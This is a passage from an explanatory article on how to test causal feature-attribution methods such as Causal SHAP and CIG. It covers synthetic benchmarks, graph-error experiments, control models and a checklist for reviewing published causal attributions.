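Some benchmarks define importance by the model alone, which suits an auditor. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) proposes one for tabular data that starts from a known mathematical function and derives each feature's importance by intervening on the inputs. The paper also criticises earlier benchmarks that give each feature only one overall importance, because they can't test explanations of single cases. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many benchmarks avoid realistic correlations between relevant and irrelevant features. Benchmarks without such correlations don't test methods on the problem that a causal graph is supposed to solve.

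### Damaging the graph on purpose

A simulation can also show how much errors in the graph matter. Michiels and colleagues removed arrows from the correct graph, reversed them or added false ones, then tested whether CIG could still find the genes that drive simulated cell development. With the correct graph, CIG scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. The table shows the results when they made these changes in the part of the graph that contains the driving genes.

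| Share of arrows affected | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50 percent | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75 percent | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows do the most harm, and directions are the less reliable part of PC's output. False arrows do little harm, probably because CIG estimates the strength of each arrow and assigns false ones a strength near zero. This supports the earlier advice to try higher significance levels, which remove fewer edges. But the researchers introduced errors into the graph at random, while PC's mistakes tend to cluster around near-duplicate features and outcomes with many causes, so a test of Causal SHAP should use the graphs that PC learns.

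They also tested the effect of omitting a variable. For features with two causes, they compared the indirect effects that CIG calculated from learned equations with those from the true equations. The median error was about 29 percent when both causes were in the graph. When they removed one cause, the error rose to 74 percent for effects that depended on an interaction between the causes and 79 percent for linear effects. Causal SHAP could be tested similarly by deleting stress from the smoking data, which changes coffee's attribution from 0 to 1.86 points.

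### Data with real interventions

Simulated data follow rules that the researchers chose, so real experiments are a valuable check. Michiels and colleagues trained a neural network to use gene activity to distinguish blood cells that had received interferon-β, an immune signalling protein, from control cells. CIG ranked the genes that regulate the response higher than two standard methods did.

However, no experiment had established which genes those were. The researchers took their causal graph from a database of published findings and identified the responsive regulators with another program that infers networks from data. When they looked for genes whose activity differed measurably between treated and untreated cells, the standard methods did better. In B cells, for example, 56 percent of CIG's top 250 genes differed in this way, against 77 percent for DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for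 neural networks, and 73 percent for integrated gradients. CIG may be favouring regulators early in the chain, as its developers suggest, but the data can't confirm that.

The experiment also intervened on the outcome, but our test requires an intervention on the features. The researchers chose which cells received interferon, so no gene caused the outcome that the network predicts. To test a claim that coffee has no effect on risk, for example, someone has to change coffee intake and observe risk.

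The yeast deletions described earlier come closer. One could train a model on data from unmodified yeast to predict a target gene's activity from the activity of the other genes, then compare each gene's attribution with how the target's activity changed when experimenters deleted that gene. Deleting a gene is a more drastic change than the variation in the training data, so the sizes of the effects may not match. But a high causal score for a gene whose deletion had no measurable effect would still count against the method.

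Intervening on a model is much easier. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for patterns inside a neural network with the effect of amplifying or removing those patterns. With 20 patterns, the rank correlations between the sizes of the scores and effects ranged from −0.30 to 0.19, and none differed reliably from zero. The paper describes this test as underpowered. With 20 patterns, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A larger analysis, which adjusted for how active each pattern was, found weak correlations of 0.15 and 0.18. Tests on medical data with a few dozen features will also be underpowered.

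### Models that do and do not use the suspicious feature

An auditor needs to know whether a method can detect a model's reliance on a merely correlated feature. The natural test is to train one model that relies on the feature and another that doesn't, then compare the method's attributions for the same cases. In the running example, marginal values pass this test, but Causal SHAP fails because it gives coffee a score of zero under both models.

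Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* why the second model is necessary. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 images of cats from 4,800 images of dogs under three conditions. In the first, they put a faint watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it helped to identify the animal. In the second, half of each group had the watermark, and in the third, no image did. Networks from the first condition clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal.

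Five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark in those networks, but they also highlighted it in the other networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance assigned to its area, while the training condition accounted for at most 3 percent. Even a simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the network, gave similar pictures.

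The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one, so attributing some importance to the watermark was justified. But that can't explain why the networks that had learned to rely on watermarks received almost the same explanations. Watermarks also received much less importance when Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as low numbers. The study tested mostly gradient-based methods on image networks, so its numbers don't apply to Causal SHAP, but tests on tables of patient data need the same controls.

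Another control is a suppressor, such as carbohydrates in Martin and Haufe's breakfast example. It should score zero if the purpose is to find causes or signs of diabetes.

### Repeating the whole procedure

Ng and colleagues report standard deviations from five runs with different random seeds, but they don't say whether each run learned a new graph. If not, the standard deviations leave out the variation from learning the graph, which may be the largest source of uncertainty.

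An analyst can separate the sources of variation by repeating the calculation in stages. The analyst first repeats only the random sampling, keeping the model and the graph fixed. The next stage is to draw new samples of the data and relearn the graph and the effects from each one, while still explaining the same model's predictions for the same people. Any additional variation comes from the graph and the effects. In the final stage, the analyst also retrains the model on each sample.

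The report should show the distribution of each feature's score across runs and how often the feature had a path to the outcome, because an average can be misleading. If smoking scores 4 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, its average is 2, a score that no run produced. Stable scores can still be wrong, so this check can only supplement the tests with known effects. Ng and colleagues list combining several possible graphs as future work.

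### Whether the scores help people decide

A correct causal attribution may still fail to improve decisions, because readers may ignore it, misread it or trust it too much. Studies of ordinary SHAP offer some guidance. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessed loan requests with the help of an AI prediction and different kinds of explanation, including a bar chart of SHAP values, a set of similar cases and a list of changes to the request that would lead to a different decision.

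In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged explanations against the requirements of European data-protection law. Some found SHAP charts only somewhat useful or too difficult. One participant thought the charts made the model understandable, but two thought they could mislead. Experts also thought the charts could help customers see where to ask further questions, even if they didn't fully understand the decision.

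Neither study tested causal attributions. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning doctors to see marginal scores, causal scores or no scores for simulated patients, for whom the true effect of each factor is known. The doctors would choose what each patient should change, and the researchers would measure how much risk each choice removes. Some cases should use a wrong graph, because a convincing but wrong score of zero for smoking could do more harm than a score that accurately reflects the model's use of coffee. In a separate task, the doctors should judge whether the model uses coffee. If causal scores improve the medical advice but make doctors miss the model's reliance on coffee, reports should show both marginal and causal scores.

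### A checklist for published causal attributions

1. **Question.** Find out whether the scores explain the model's output or the real outcome.
2. **Graph.** Look for the full graph, its source and the reasons for any arrows that experts required or ruled out. If an algorithm learned it, the paper should name the independence test, the significance level and the sample size.
3. **Outcome node.** Check that the graph contains the recorded outcome and not the model's prediction, if the scores are meant to guide action.
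4. **Undirected edges.** See what the analysts did with them. An average over several possible effects should come with the smallest and largest one.
5. **Hidden causes.** Ask which common causes nobody measured and how strong they would have to be to change the conclusion.
6. **Lost causes.** Check whether any feature with a known effect received zero.
7. **Raw scores.** For Causal SHAP, ask for the scores before rescaling, the rescaling factor and the units of the features. A negative factor means that the signs have flipped.
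8. **Comparison scores.** Marginal Shapley values for the same cases should appear next to the causal ones, so that readers can see what the model uses.
9. **Reference.** In a simulation, find out how the authors defined the correct scores and whether the suspicious feature counts towards the error. The results should cover many data sets and many people.
10. **Controls.** Look for models that use the suspicious feature and models that ignore it, and for simulations with a hidden cause.
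11. **Type of evidence.** Treat insertion scores as evidence about prediction only. A causal claim needs known effects from a simulation or measured effects from an experiment.
12. **Stability.** Check whether the uncertainty figures include relearning the graph, and whether the differences between methods are larger than that uncertainty.
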